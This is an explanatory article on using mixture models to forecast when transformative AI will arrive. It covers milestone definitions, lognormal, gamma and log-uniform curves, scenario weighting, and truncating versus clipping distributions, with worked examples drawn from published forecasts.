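# Mixture models of when transformative AI will arrive

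## Arrival dates as probabilities, and what a mixture is

Transformative AI is hypothetical AI that would change society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Nobody knows when or whether it will arrive, and people who have thought hard about the question give answers decades apart. Individual forecasters are often divided too. Someone may think it likely that AI systems will soon do most AI research, which would make transformative AI arrive sooner, but also take seriously the possibility that today's methods lack something essential, which would make it arrive much later. A mixture model combines both possibilities in one forecast. The forecaster gives each scenario its own probability distribution over dates, decides how probable each scenario is, and adds the distributions together, weighted by those probabilities.

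### What counts as arrival

The definition of transformative AI comes from the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) wanted a term that would cover any system with a large enough effect, even one that lacked many human abilities. Comparing AI's effect with that of the industrial revolution leaves a lot to judgment, so he also gave a more detailed definition, which AI could meet in several ways. It could do everything that human scientists do in developing a technology that then drives a transition on that scale. It could perform, at about the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages. Or it could be something like surveillance or autonomous weaponry, advanced enough to drive the transition itself.

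People often take "transformative AI" to mean a smaller change than intended. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser attributes this partly to talk of a "4th industrial revolution". To show the size of change he meant, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The shift that followed the industrial revolution was much larger than the effect of the Black Death or of the two world wars. However, *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) raises the objection that it is far from obvious what change on that scale would mean in practice. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), an expert survey, instead uses the term for AI that replaces humans in at least half of economically useful work.

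Many forecasts are about other milestones, and the choice of milestone can move the forecast date by decades. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", which is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It also asked about "full automation of labor", which is reached when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply. The two definitions are nearly the same, yet the survey's 50% date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for full automation of labor, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the think tank RAND. *Timelines to Transformative AI*, from Convergence Analysis, suggests that the word "automation" may have made respondents think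 of machines in actual use, although the survey had told them to consider only feasibility.

Sarma and colleagues recommend distinguishing when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in products and workplaces, and when it measurably affects society. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity, though the gap for AI may be shorter because software spreads much faster. A computer scientist who expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. AGI has no agreed definition, but most definitions describe AI with roughly human-level ability across most kinds of work.

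The same person will also name different dates for different milestones. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Timelines June 2025* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel would take an even bet that AI can do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and that it can learn on the job as well as a human in any white-collar work by 2032. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, tracks several milestones, including the Automated Coder. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

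### The arrival date as a random quantity

Once a forecaster has chosen a milestone, she can express her uncertainty about its arrival date by distributing a total probability of 1 over the possible dates. The probability density is a curve over those dates, and the area under it between any two dates is the probability that the milestone arrives between them. The cumulative probability, F(t), is the probability that the milestone arrives by date t.

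Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project has published a distribution that shows how these quantities differ. The philosopher Toby Ord discusses it in *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 Forethought essay. Kokotajlo's milestone is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which his group calls TED-AI. He gives a 28% probability that it arrives during the US presidential term ending in January 2029, 35% during the next term, 13% during the one after that, and 24% later. The cumulative probability is therefore 28% by January 2029, 63% by January 2033, and 76% by January 2037.

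The median is the date at which the cumulative probability reaches 50%, which for Kokotajlo is in 2030. His 10th percentile, the date by which he gives arrival a 10% chance, is 2027, and his 90th is sometime after 2050. The density peaks in 2028, so he considers that year more likely than any other, but he gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. Someone who heard only "2030" would probably imagine a margin of a year or so. In the Forethought essay, Ord argues that a policymaker who had the whole curve explained to her would conclude that Kokotajlo has more or less no idea when it will happen. Ord thinks this is a fair summary of his own view too.

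A forecaster may also doubt that the milestone will ever arrive. In that case F(t) levels off below 1, and the remainder is the probability of "never". *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a similar case, with a cutoff of 2100. The institute asked its panel about a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming that this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives overall chances of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. These figures are approximate because the median 80% and the median dates may come from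 different experts. The overall chance therefore passes one half somewhere between 2050 and 2065, noticeably later than the headline median of 2050.

Forecasts like these need a curve that starts at the present, rises to a peak and trails off a long way to the right. A common choice is the lognormal distribution. A delay T is lognormal when its logarithm follows the bell-shaped normal distribution. Two numbers fix the curve: the median delay m, and the spread σ, which is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the delay. In symbols,

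T = m · e^(σZ), and so F(t) = Φ(ln(t/m) / σ),

where Z is a draw from the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and Φ is that distribution's cumulative probability. Because of the logarithm, early and late arrivals are symmetrical as ratios and lopsided in years. With a median of 12 years and σ = 0.6, the 10th percentile is 5.6 years and the 90th is 25.9 years. Each is a factor of about 2.2 away from the median, but the early one is only 6 years from it and the late one 14.

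In the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel calls AGI timelines "very lognormal" because the probability of AGI arriving in any given year drops after this decade if it has not come by then. Developers have been increasing the computing power they use to train leading systems more than fourfold a year, and he thinks chips, electricity and money cannot support such growth beyond this decade.

Ord's own forecast is hard to fit with a single lognormal curve. He defines transformative AI loosely as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, about 12 years away when he wrote, and his 80% interval runs from 3 years to 100. The early end is a factor of 4 from the median, and the late end is a factor of more than 8. A lognormal would put both ends the same factor from the median, but a sum of several lognormals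 can fit the uneven interval.

### Adding the scenarios together

In a mixture, each scenario's distribution of arrival dates is a component, and the probability that the forecaster gives to the scenario is the component's weight. The weights are never negative and sum to 1. The cumulative probability of the mixture is the weighted sum

F(t) = w₁F₁(t) + w₂F₂(t) + … + wₙFₙ(t),

and the density of the mixture is the same weighted sum of the components' densities.

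The following example uses invented weights, medians and spreads to illustrate the arithmetic. It counts time in years from 1 January 2027 and assumes that transformative AI has not arrived before then. In the Fast scenario, AI soon takes over much of AI research and progress speeds up. In the Middle scenario, progress continues but runs into ordinary obstacles. In the Slow scenario, transformative AI needs ideas that nobody has yet had. A never component, whose cumulative probability is zero at every date, covers the possibility that it never arrives. The example does not truncate the lognormal curves (remove the probability beyond some bound and rescale the rest) or clip them (move that probability onto the bound).

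| Component | Weight | Median delay | Spread σ | Arrival within 3 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.35 | 3 years | 0.6 | 50.0% | 80.3% | 97.8% |
| Middle | 0.40 | 12 years | 0.6 | 1.0% | 7.2% | 38.1% |
| Slow | 0.20 | 50 years | 0.8 | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| Never | 0.05 | none | none | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mixture | 1.00 | | | 17.9% | 31.0% | 49.9% |

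For example, the five-year figure is 0.35 × 80.3% + 0.40 × 7.2% + 0.20 × 0.2% = 31.0%. The mixture's median arrival date is January 2037, just over ten years away.

The formula also describes a two-step procedure, which is to draw a scenario with probability equal to its weight and then draw a date from that scenario's distribution. Out of 1,000 draws, about 350 come from Fast, 400 from Middle, 200 from Slow and 50 from Never. About 281 of the Fast draws have a date before 1 January 2032, as do about 29 of the Middle draws and hardly any of the Slow ones. The total is about 310 in 1,000, the same 31% as before.

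Statisticians use this two-step reading for mixtures in general. *Latent discrete parameterization*, a page in the manual for the statistical programming language Stan, describes a hidden variable z that takes a value according to the weights and determines which component the outcome comes from. Stan's *Summing out the responsibility parameter* calculates the probability of an outcome by adding up over all the possible values of z, which gives the weighted sum of the components. Similarly, the forecaster doesn't know which one of her scenarios is true, so the mixture is what she should believe about the date in the meantime.

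Mixing the scenarios is quite different from averaging their dates. The Never scenario has no date to average, and the weighted average of the other three median delays is 16.7 years, which points to autumn 2043. The Fast scenario gives a 99.8% chance of arrival before then, while Slow gives only about 9%. The mixture puts around 1.6% probability per year on dates near autumn 2043, compared with more than 8% per year around January 2030. The result also differs from the mixture if one draws a date independently from each of the three scenarios and takes the weighted average of the draws. That average would fall within the first three years less than once in a thousand tries, because the date drawn from Slow would have to be extremely early. The mixture gives those three years nearly 18%. An averaged date would therefore hide the Fast scenario from someone deciding whether to prepare for early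 arrival.

### One undecided forecaster, or several who disagree

The example describes one person who is unsure which scenario is true. Forecasters often reason this way without writing down a formula. A participant in the forum thread *To what extent is your AGI timeline bimodal* described their distribution as bumpy because either ordinary progress in deep learning is enough, which makes a bump within the next two decades, or a big roadblock requires a scientific breakthrough, which could come at any time and makes no bump. *Views on when AGI comes* puts the median around 2075, treats the number of missing insights as unknown, and suggests a mixture of Erlang distributions as a starting point for a model. An Erlang distribution describes the wait for a fixed number of steps to happen in sequence, so each component would stand for a different number of missing insights.

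Forecasters can also be uncertain about which method to trust. For *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), each AI Futures Project author weighted three ways of extrapolating to the Automated Coder. The first uses the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, the second uses the speed-up that AI gives software engineers, and the third uses the revenue of the leading AI company. The group then combined the results in a weighted mixture.

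The same formula can instead combine several people's forecasts. In the Forethought essay, Ord takes the distributions that Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil gave in 2023 for when AI will be able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs, and remarks that one could do a lot worse than a mixture of the three. Here a weight measures how much the reader trusts a forecaster. Each component includes that forecaster's doubts and may itself be a mixture of scenarios, in which case the weights multiply. For example, a scenario with weight 0.35 in the forecast of someone who has a weight of one third gets an overall weight of about 0.12. It remains an open question whether a mixture is the best way to pool forecasts, since one could also average the dates at which the forecasters reach the same probability.

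For either use, the components must concern the same milestone. If someone mixed the 2023 survey's answers on high-level machine intelligence with its answers on full automation of labor, in equal parts, much of the width of the result would come from how AI Impacts phrased two questions to the same group of researchers. The components must also assume the same conditions. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project decided that all its forecasts would assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. A forecaster who expects some intervention is answering a different question, and would need to adjust the project's forecasts for it before mixing them with her own.

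## Choosing the scenarios and the shape of each

People who give different dates for the same milestone usually disagree about what drives AI progress and what could slow it down. Each of their accounts can become a component of a mixture.

In February 2026 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published a ready-made set of scenarios. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe futures in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They judge that the evidence can't rule out any of the four and deliberately give no probabilities. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the same scenarios. If progress continues, AI in 2030 can do many professional tasks that take a person a month. If progress slows, AI is a useful assistant that can't robustly learn new skills.

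The OECD scenarios describe the world in 2030, but a forecaster who wants arrival dates also needs to know what happens afterwards. That depends on what causes any slowdown. Developers might run short of chips and electricity, or nobody might work out how to make AI learn on the job. One OECD scenario includes both causes, but new factories and power stations would fix only the shortage. Sorting scenarios by cause is therefore better for forecasting dates.

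### What forecasters think will set the date

The earliest dates come from people who expect AI to take over AI research, so that each generation of systems helps build the next one faster. In autumn 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported on how far this had gone inside Anthropic. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's summary, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (uncertainty range 1.3 to 3 times), and METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. In *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 below 50%, but not far below.

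Ege Erdil, a forecaster formerly at the research group Epoch AI, had argued against this account in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025). He thinks a researcher's job is about as hard to automate as remote work in general, and that extra research effort soon runs into shortages of data and of computing power (compute) for experiments. He gave about a 10% chance that, in the following decade, algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold for at least a few months while the stock of compute no more than doubled. METR's finding makes 10% look low, but it doesn't settle the matter, because a twofold speed-up is far short of tenfold and Anthropic's compute was growing too.

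Other forecasters expect present trends to continue, but they have to choose which one to extrapolate. A popular choice is METR's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a person) that AI completes at a given success rate. For software tasks at 50% success, it doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Erdil prefers to extrapolate revenue. He estimates that the world's remote workers earn about $20 trillion a year, and that Nvidia's revenue would reach that level seven or eight years after 2025 if its growth continued. He expects growth to slow, as it did for internet companies after 2000, so his median for the full automation of remote work was about 20 years, with around a 30% chance within 10. Extrapolating labor's share of the US economy would give a century or longer.

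A third group thinks that the growth of compute will slow before the milestone is reached. Developers may not run out of capacity before 2030. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that by then they could train a system with 100,000 times the compute of GPT-4, when the current trend needs only 10,000 times. Whether investors will keep paying is less certain. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) calculate what a slowdown would do. They write the time horizon as

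Y = F(A·C),

where C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the algorithms. Algorithms improve at a rate that depends on E, the compute spent on experiments:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ.

The parameter β reflects how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and λ reflects how much extra experiments help. If E grows exponentially, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Since the time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, the model implies that their growth rates are proportional, so when compute growth halves, each doubling of the time horizon takes twice as long.

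Whitfill and colleagues checked this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, whose members differ in size but share their algorithms. A single slope relating log compute to log time horizon explained about 91% of the variation left after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks, or 95% after a correction for how efficiently each model used its compute. They don't consider this decisive, because the curves flatten somewhat at the top. They then used OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. This moved the projected arrival of AI that completes month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033, and that of AI that completes them 80% of the time to seven years later than on the old trend. In the model, more or better researchers can't speed anything up, which excludes the possibility that AI research automates itself. The model therefore describes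 one component clearly but is a poor forecast by itself.

Some people think that AI research still lacks an essential idea. In a June 2025 essay cross-posted as *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, Dwarkesh Patel called AGI timelines "very lognormal" and argued that the missing ability is continual learning. A language model can pick up a user's preferences within a session, but it forgets them afterwards. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes. Patel thought that if progress stopped, AI would replace less than a quarter of white-collar employment. But once models could learn on the job, he thought, copies doing different jobs could pool what they learned, and AI might become superintelligent quite quickly.

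Guests on Patel's podcast took similar positions that autumn. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that models generalize "dramatically worse than people", and Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder, said that AGI was a decade away. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, he had watched predictions in the field for 15 years, and when he averaged things out, it felt like a decade. *Quickly, There’s No Time* lists Patel among the people who have since shortened their timelines, following the METR report.

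### Real-world work and slow adoption

The last account covers two obstacles that belong in different places in a mixture. AI may be worse at real work than at benchmarks, or organizations may be slow to use AI that is good enough.

The writer Ramez Naam argues for the first in *The Real World vs the Graphs* (2026). He compares benchmark extrapolations with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, AI could handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI (after Naam's adjustment for unclear requests and faulty tools) and about nine minutes at Google, while the benchmark extrapolations were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if it stayed constant, it would delay any milestone by about three years at seven months per doubling. Naam says that the gap is growing, which would mean that AI is also improving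 more slowly in real use than on benchmarks.

The 80% threshold matters a lot. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% seven months earlier. In OpenAI's data, then, agents complete these long tasks nearly half the time but only short ones reliably. Forecasters who disagree about Naam's argument may be disagreeing about how reliable AI must be to reach the milestone.

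Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make both arguments in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and report that in their tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading agents produced. But they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and put more emphasis on adoption. AI might find drugs faster, for example, but clinical trials would still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor set out this view in 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, which counts even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

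Slow adoption isn't an alternative to the other accounts, because people have to put capable AI to use whatever produces it. If the milestone is a capability, adoption matters only where it feeds back into development, for example by supplying money and data. If the milestone is a change in society, adoption adds a delay to every component. The delay can be large. Erdil's median for automating remote work was about 2045, but *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives 2055 to 2060 as his median for US economic growth above 5%.

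The adoption delay will probably differ between scenarios. If AI research automates itself, very capable systems could help companies install AI. If transformative AI has to wait for a missing idea, the world might have had decades to get used to weaker AI by the time it arrives. A forecaster should therefore draw the scenario first, then a date for the capability, then an adoption delay suited to that scenario.

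### One forecaster's reasons, read as a mixture

Scott Alexander's forecast combines most of these accounts. In *My AI Opinions*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

He starts by assuming that a trend continues and AI's time horizons reach human level around the early end of that range. This would happen sooner if AI sped up its own development, which he calls one of the biggest blank spots in his model. It would happen later if progress stalled, if AI needed a kind of memory that workarounds can't supply, or if the compute shortage he expects around 2028 slowed progress more than he thinks. He puts the last quarter of his probability after 2045, mostly because he may be "fundamentally wrong about everything", and partly out of respect for the "normal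 technology" view. On adoption, he gives a 25% chance that AI will be doing half of knowledge-work jobs within three years of being able to do 90% of them, and a 50% chance within ten years.

Alexander doesn't give weights for these accounts, and nobody could recover them from his dates. A 25% chance by 2027 could come from a weight of 0.25 on a scenario in which AGI is certain by then, or from a weight of 0.5 on one in which it has a 50% chance. A forecaster would revise the two versions differently if 2027 passed without AGI.

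A single lognormal curve doesn't fit his dates. If he was counting from mid-2026 to the end of each year he named, his median is 8.5 years away and his 75% date is 19.5 years away. A lognormal curve through those two points gives about an 8% chance by the end of 2027, while he gives 25%. A separate, fast component produces this sort of extra early probability.

### Choosing a curve for each scenario

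Each scenario needs a curve, and forecasters often use the normal distribution because it is familiar. A participant in the forum thread *What’s a good probability distribution family* thought that people typically assumed something like 2040 plus or minus 10 years. One problem with such a curve is that the longer AGI takes to arrive, the higher the probability that it will arrive soon. If the 10 years is the standard deviation, someone who reached 2050 without AGI would have to give it a 58% chance of arriving in the next five years, and someone who reached 2060 without it would have to give it 73%. Most people would instead start to suspect that they had misunderstood the problem.

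A normal curve is also symmetrical, so a wide one extends into the past. The table shows this with four families of curves fitted to Erdil's two figures, roughly 30% within 10 years and 50% within 20. The curves are only illustrations, since two figures don't determine a shape.

| Family | Before the forecast date | In the first 3 years | More than 50 years away | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
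| Normal | 14.7% | 3.9% | 5.8% | 44 years |
| Gamma, one step | 0% | 9.9% | 17.7% | 66 years |
| Log-uniform | 0% | 0% | 23.6% | 80 years |
| Lognormal | 0% | 7.6% | 24.4% | 109 years |

The normal curve gives a 15% chance that AI had already automated all remote work in 2025. The other three rule that out, but they differ over the next few years and the far future because each family assumes a different cause of the delay.

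A lognormal curve suits a delay that is the product of many uncertain factors. For example, the time left might be the amount of progress still needed divided by the speed of progress, and a forecaster could be wrong about either by a factor of two. The lognormal is therefore a natural choice for a scenario in which current trends continue. It can also be used for a scenario in which AI automates AI research, though the forecaster might prefer to simulate progress with a rising growth rate.

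The Erlang distribution, mentioned earlier as a model for missing insights, is a gamma curve with a whole number of steps. It assumes that each step has the same chance of happening in any year. The number of steps strongly affects the chance of early arrival. One missing idea with a median wait of 20 years gives a 9.9% chance of arrival in the first three years, while three ideas needed in sequence, with the same median total wait, give 0.8%. The one-idea curve is the one in the table, and it gives 29% rather than 30% within ten years.

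A log-uniform curve gives equal probability to every doubling of the delay between a lower and an upper bound. It suits a forecaster who doesn't know even the order of magnitude of the delay, but the forecast then depends heavily on the bounds. In the table the bounds are 3.5 and 113 years, so the curve gives no probability to the first three years.

Applying the same idea to compute instead of time gives a clearer version of Patel's argument. Suppose each doubling of training compute has the same 2% chance of producing AGI. If compute grows fourfold a year, it doubles twice, so the chance is about 4% a year. If growth slows to one doubling every two years after 2030, the chance drops to 1% a year. Patel adds in the essay that algorithmic progress would then have to take over, but that researchers will already have found the easy improvements. This argument supports a sharp drop around 2030,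 whereas a lognormal curve declines smoothly. A mixture with a separate component for slower compute growth would represent his view better than the lognormal he named.

One participant in the *What's a good probability distribution family* thread called the lognormal a good first guess but said its tails are too thin at both ends, and suggested the similar but heavier-tailed log-logistic. He also guessed that the best forecast built from several causes would beat a simple curve by only one or two bits, meaning it would put two to four times as much probability on the date that turned out to be right. Though only a guess, this is a good reason not to spend weeks choosing between similar curves. Another participant suggested a mixture of lognormals.

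### Dividing up the possibilities

The weights only make sense if exactly one scenario is true, but as described above, more than one could be. Patel expected both a compute slowdown and a missing idea, and an AI that automated research might well find the missing idea itself.

One remedy is to ask yes-or-no questions in a fixed order. In this example, with invented weights, a forecaster first sets aside 0.10 for routes she hasn't foreseen and for the possibility that the milestone is never reached. For the other 0.90, she asks whether AI's own work will speed up AI progress at least fivefold before the milestone. She gives this 40%, so the self-automating research scenario gets 0.36. If it doesn't happen, she asks whether the milestone needs a fundamentally new idea. She thinks this is as likely as not, so the missing idea scenario gets 0.27. If no new idea is needed, she asks whether compute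 growth will slow before the milestone. She gives that two chances in three, so the compute slowdown scenario gets 0.18 and the continuing trends scenario gets 0.09. The weights sum to 1, and each case belongs to only one scenario. If an AI researcher speeds up progress fivefold and then discovers continual learning, for example, that case belongs under self-automation because that question comes first.

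The fivefold threshold is arbitrary, but the scenario needs some threshold. With a threshold of two, the scenario may already have begun, based on METR's estimate. The order of the questions also limits the shape of the curves. Compute growth can't stay on trend for decades, so a date in 2060 would belong to another scenario, and the curve for continuing trends must not have a long tail.

The remainder needs a curve too, although by definition the forecaster has no account of it. The forecaster can base the curve on little more than the record of failure to build AGI so far. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains a model of this kind by Tom Davidson, whose central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, given that it hadn't yet arrived. Even this may be too high for the remainder, because it includes every route to AGI rather than only cases in which the named scenarios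 are false.

The list of scenarios can also distort the weights. Suppose a forecaster has five scenarios (the four above and the remainder), can't choose between them, and gives each a weight of 0.2. Self-automating research has an 80% chance of producing the milestone within five years and each of the others has a 10% chance, so the mixture gives 24%. She then reads more about self-automation and splits it into three versions, one led by an American company, one by a Chinese company, and one in which AI also designs the chips. Each version keeps the 80% chance. With seven scenarios at equal weights, self-automation has three sevenths of the total, and the five-year chance rises to 40%, even though she has learned nothing about when AI will arrive. The same thing can happen less obviously when someone gives every scenario on a list a modest weight because it sounds plausible, then rescales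 the weights to sum to 1.

Weighting a broad scenario before dividing it keeps it from gaining weight by having more versions. If self-automation has a weight of 0.2, the weights of its three versions must add up to 0.2, and adding more versions must not change that total. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* makes this easy by grouping its five scenarios under three trajectories, in which AI progress has slowed, continued or taken off by 2030. Equal weights on the five scenarios would favor the trajectories with more scenarios, so a forecaster should weight the trajectories first.

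Splitting is still useful when the versions have different dates, because it gives a better curve for the broad scenario. As a check, the forecaster can merge the versions again and ask whether she would have given the merged scenario that weight if she had never split it. She can also estimate the chance of arrival within five years directly and compare it with the mixture's estimate. If the two are far apart, she should find out which scenario causes the difference before changing any numbers.

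## Truncating and clipping a scenario's distribution

The normal curve in the table above gives a 15% chance that AI had automated all remote work before Erdil made his forecast, although he did not believe this. A forecaster chooses a normal curve for its center and width, but the curve also assigns probability to impossible dates. The forecaster can truncate the curve, which removes those dates and rescales the rest, or clip it, which moves their probability to the earliest possible date and leaves a spike there.

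### Where the bounds come from

The most common bound is the present, because people forecast a milestone's arrival only if they think it hasn't arrived yet. A lognormal curve that starts at the forecast date initially has no probability in the past, but it needs this bound too once the forecast is a few years old. In the three-scenario example, the Fast scenario has a median delay of 3 years from 1 January 2027. If transformative AI hasn't arrived by 1 January 2030, half of that curve lies in the past, and the remaining half has its median in mid-2031.

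Some future dates are impossible too. If a milestone depends on a training run in a data center that opens in 2029, it can't arrive before 2029. If the milestone is a change in society, a forecaster may think that even a perfect AI system released tomorrow would need two years to bring it about.

The upper bound is usually the question's end date, because surveys and forecasting tournaments need a cutoff. The Forecasting Research Institute, for example, asked its panel about AGI before 2100.

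### The formulas

Suppose a component has density f(t) and cumulative probability F(t), and only dates between a and b are possible. Software documentation from AI4CI gives the truncated versions:

f_T(t) = f(t) / (F(b) − F(a)) between a and b, and 0 elsewhere,

F_T(t) = (F(t) − F(a)) / (F(b) − F(a)),

Q_T(p) = Q(F(a) + p · (F(b) − F(a))).

F_T(t) is the probability of arrival by t, given that arrival falls between a and b. Without an upper bound, F(b) is 1. Q(p) is the date at which the original cumulative probability reaches p, and Q_T(0.5) is the median of the truncated distribution.

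Clipping leaves the cumulative probability alone between the bounds:

F_C(t) = 0 before a, F(t) from a until b, and 1 from b onward.

Cook (2020) points out in *Truncated distributions vs clipped distributions* that a clipped distribution is itself a mixture. It has a spike at a with weight F(a), a spike at b with weight 1 − F(b), and a continuous component between them, which is the truncated distribution.

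Suppose the present is the start of 2027 and a scenario's distribution is a normal curve centered at the start of 2030, with a standard deviation of 4 years. The present is 0.75 standard deviations below the center, so F(a) = Φ(−0.75) = 22.7% of the probability lies in the past. The truncated median is the date by which the original curve reaches 22.7% plus half of the remaining 77.3%, or 61.3%. That date is 0.288 standard deviations, or 1.15 years, after the center, at about 2031.2. Clipping puts the 22.7% on 1 January 2027 and keeps the median at 2030, because half the probability still falls before then.

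The two versions differ most in the near future. The truncated curve gives an 11% chance of arrival during 2027, while the clipped curve gives 31%, most of it from the spike.

Truncation doesn't suit a forecaster who wants a median of 2030 either, because it gives her 2031.2. To get 2030 from a truncated normal curve with the same standard deviation, she would have to move the center to about October 2027. The curve would then peak more than two years before its median, which she may not believe. A lognormal curve with a median delay of three years gives her the median she wants without truncation.

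### Choosing between them

Cook calls clipped distributions "mostly a nuisance". They arise when a sensor can't register values past some limit, or when an online form doesn't accept them. People also clip extreme values in personal data to protect privacy. But a reader's comment under his post gives daily rainfall as a case where clipping makes sense. If many random events add to or subtract from the day's total, it would be roughly normal were negative values possible. Clipping the curve at zero gives a sizeable chance of no rain, which matches how rainfall behaves.

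Clipping therefore suits cases where a real constraint holds the quantity at the bound. In the data center example, an AI project that would otherwise have succeeded in 2028 has to wait, and might succeed as soon as the data center opens. A spike at the opening date is a crude but reasonable way to represent that. If the forecaster instead concludes that the early dates were a mistake, because the problem is harder than her curve assumed, she should truncate.

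Truncating the Fast scenario at a lower bound of two years raises its median from 3 years to 3.6. Clipping it at the same bound leaves the median at 3 years and puts a 25% chance on exactly two years.

When the bound is the present, truncation is nearly always right. Clipping puts a spike on today's date, which means that the milestone may already have arrived and so contradicts the forecaster's starting assumption. She might want such a spike for a milestone that a company could reach in secret, but she should then estimate the chance of a secret arrival directly, because the 23% in the example comes only from the left tail of a normal curve.

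### Truncating before or after mixing

With several components, the order of the steps matters. An equal mixture could combine the normal curve from the example with another centered at the start of 2045, with a standard deviation of 10 years. Only 3.6% of the 2045 curve lies before 2027, compared with 22.7% of the 2030 curve.

If the forecaster truncates each curve and then mixes them, both keep a weight of 0.5. If she mixes them first and then truncates the result, the 2030 curve loses more probability than the 2045 curve, and rescaling doesn't give it back. With a lower bound a, the new weight of component i is

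wᵢ′ = wᵢ(1 − Fᵢ(a)) / (w₁(1 − F₁(a)) + … + wₙ(1 − Fₙ(a))).

For the 2030 curve this is 0.5 × 0.773 / (0.5 × 0.773 + 0.5 × 0.964) = 0.445. The table compares the results, where "by 2035" means before the start of 2035.

| Treatment | Weight of 2030 curve | Weight of 2045 curve | Arrival during 2027 | Arrival by 2035 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip, before or after mixing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 17.7% | 52.7% | 2034.3 |
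| Truncate each curve, then mix | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.7% | 49.5% | 2035.1 |
| Mix, then truncate | 0.445 | 0.555 | 5.2% | 45.5% | 2036.2 |

Clipping gives the same answer in either order, because it doesn't change any cumulative probability after the bound.

The two kinds of truncation are easy to tell apart when a computer draws the dates at random. Cook describes the usual way to sample from a truncated distribution, which is to redraw a date until it falls within the bounds. For the 2030 curve, this takes about 1.3 draws per accepted date. In a mixture, the program first draws a scenario and then a date from it. If the date is in the past, the program can keep the scenario and redraw only the date, which truncates each component separately, or redraw both, which truncates the whole mixture.

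Whether to truncate the components before or after mixing them depends on when the forecaster set the weights. Suppose she sets them at the start of 2027, knowing that transformative AI hasn't arrived. Her weight of 0.5 on the 2030 scenario already takes that into account, and the part of its curve before 2027 never represented her beliefs. She should truncate each component separately, then mix them. If she mixed first, truncating would lower the 2030 scenario's weight because of a prediction she never made.

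Now suppose she wrote down both curves and both weights in 2020. Almost all of the 2030 curve was in the future then, and it gave transformative AI about a 22% chance of arriving before 2027. Transformative AI didn't arrive in that time, which counts against the scenario, so she should truncate the whole mixture and let the weights change, as a later section explains. If she also lowers the weight by hand because nothing has happened, she counts the same evidence twice.

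### What the software does

*Squigglepy* is a Python package for probabilistic estimates, written mainly by the forecaster Peter Wildeford. Its mixture function takes a list of distributions and a list of weights. Many of its distributions also accept the options lclip and rclip, which clip values to a lower and an upper bound. In the package's own example, a normal distribution has lclip=0 and rclip=5, so values below 0 become 0 and values above 5 become 5. Someone who adds lclip=0 to the 2030 curve to remove the past will therefore put a 23% chance on today.

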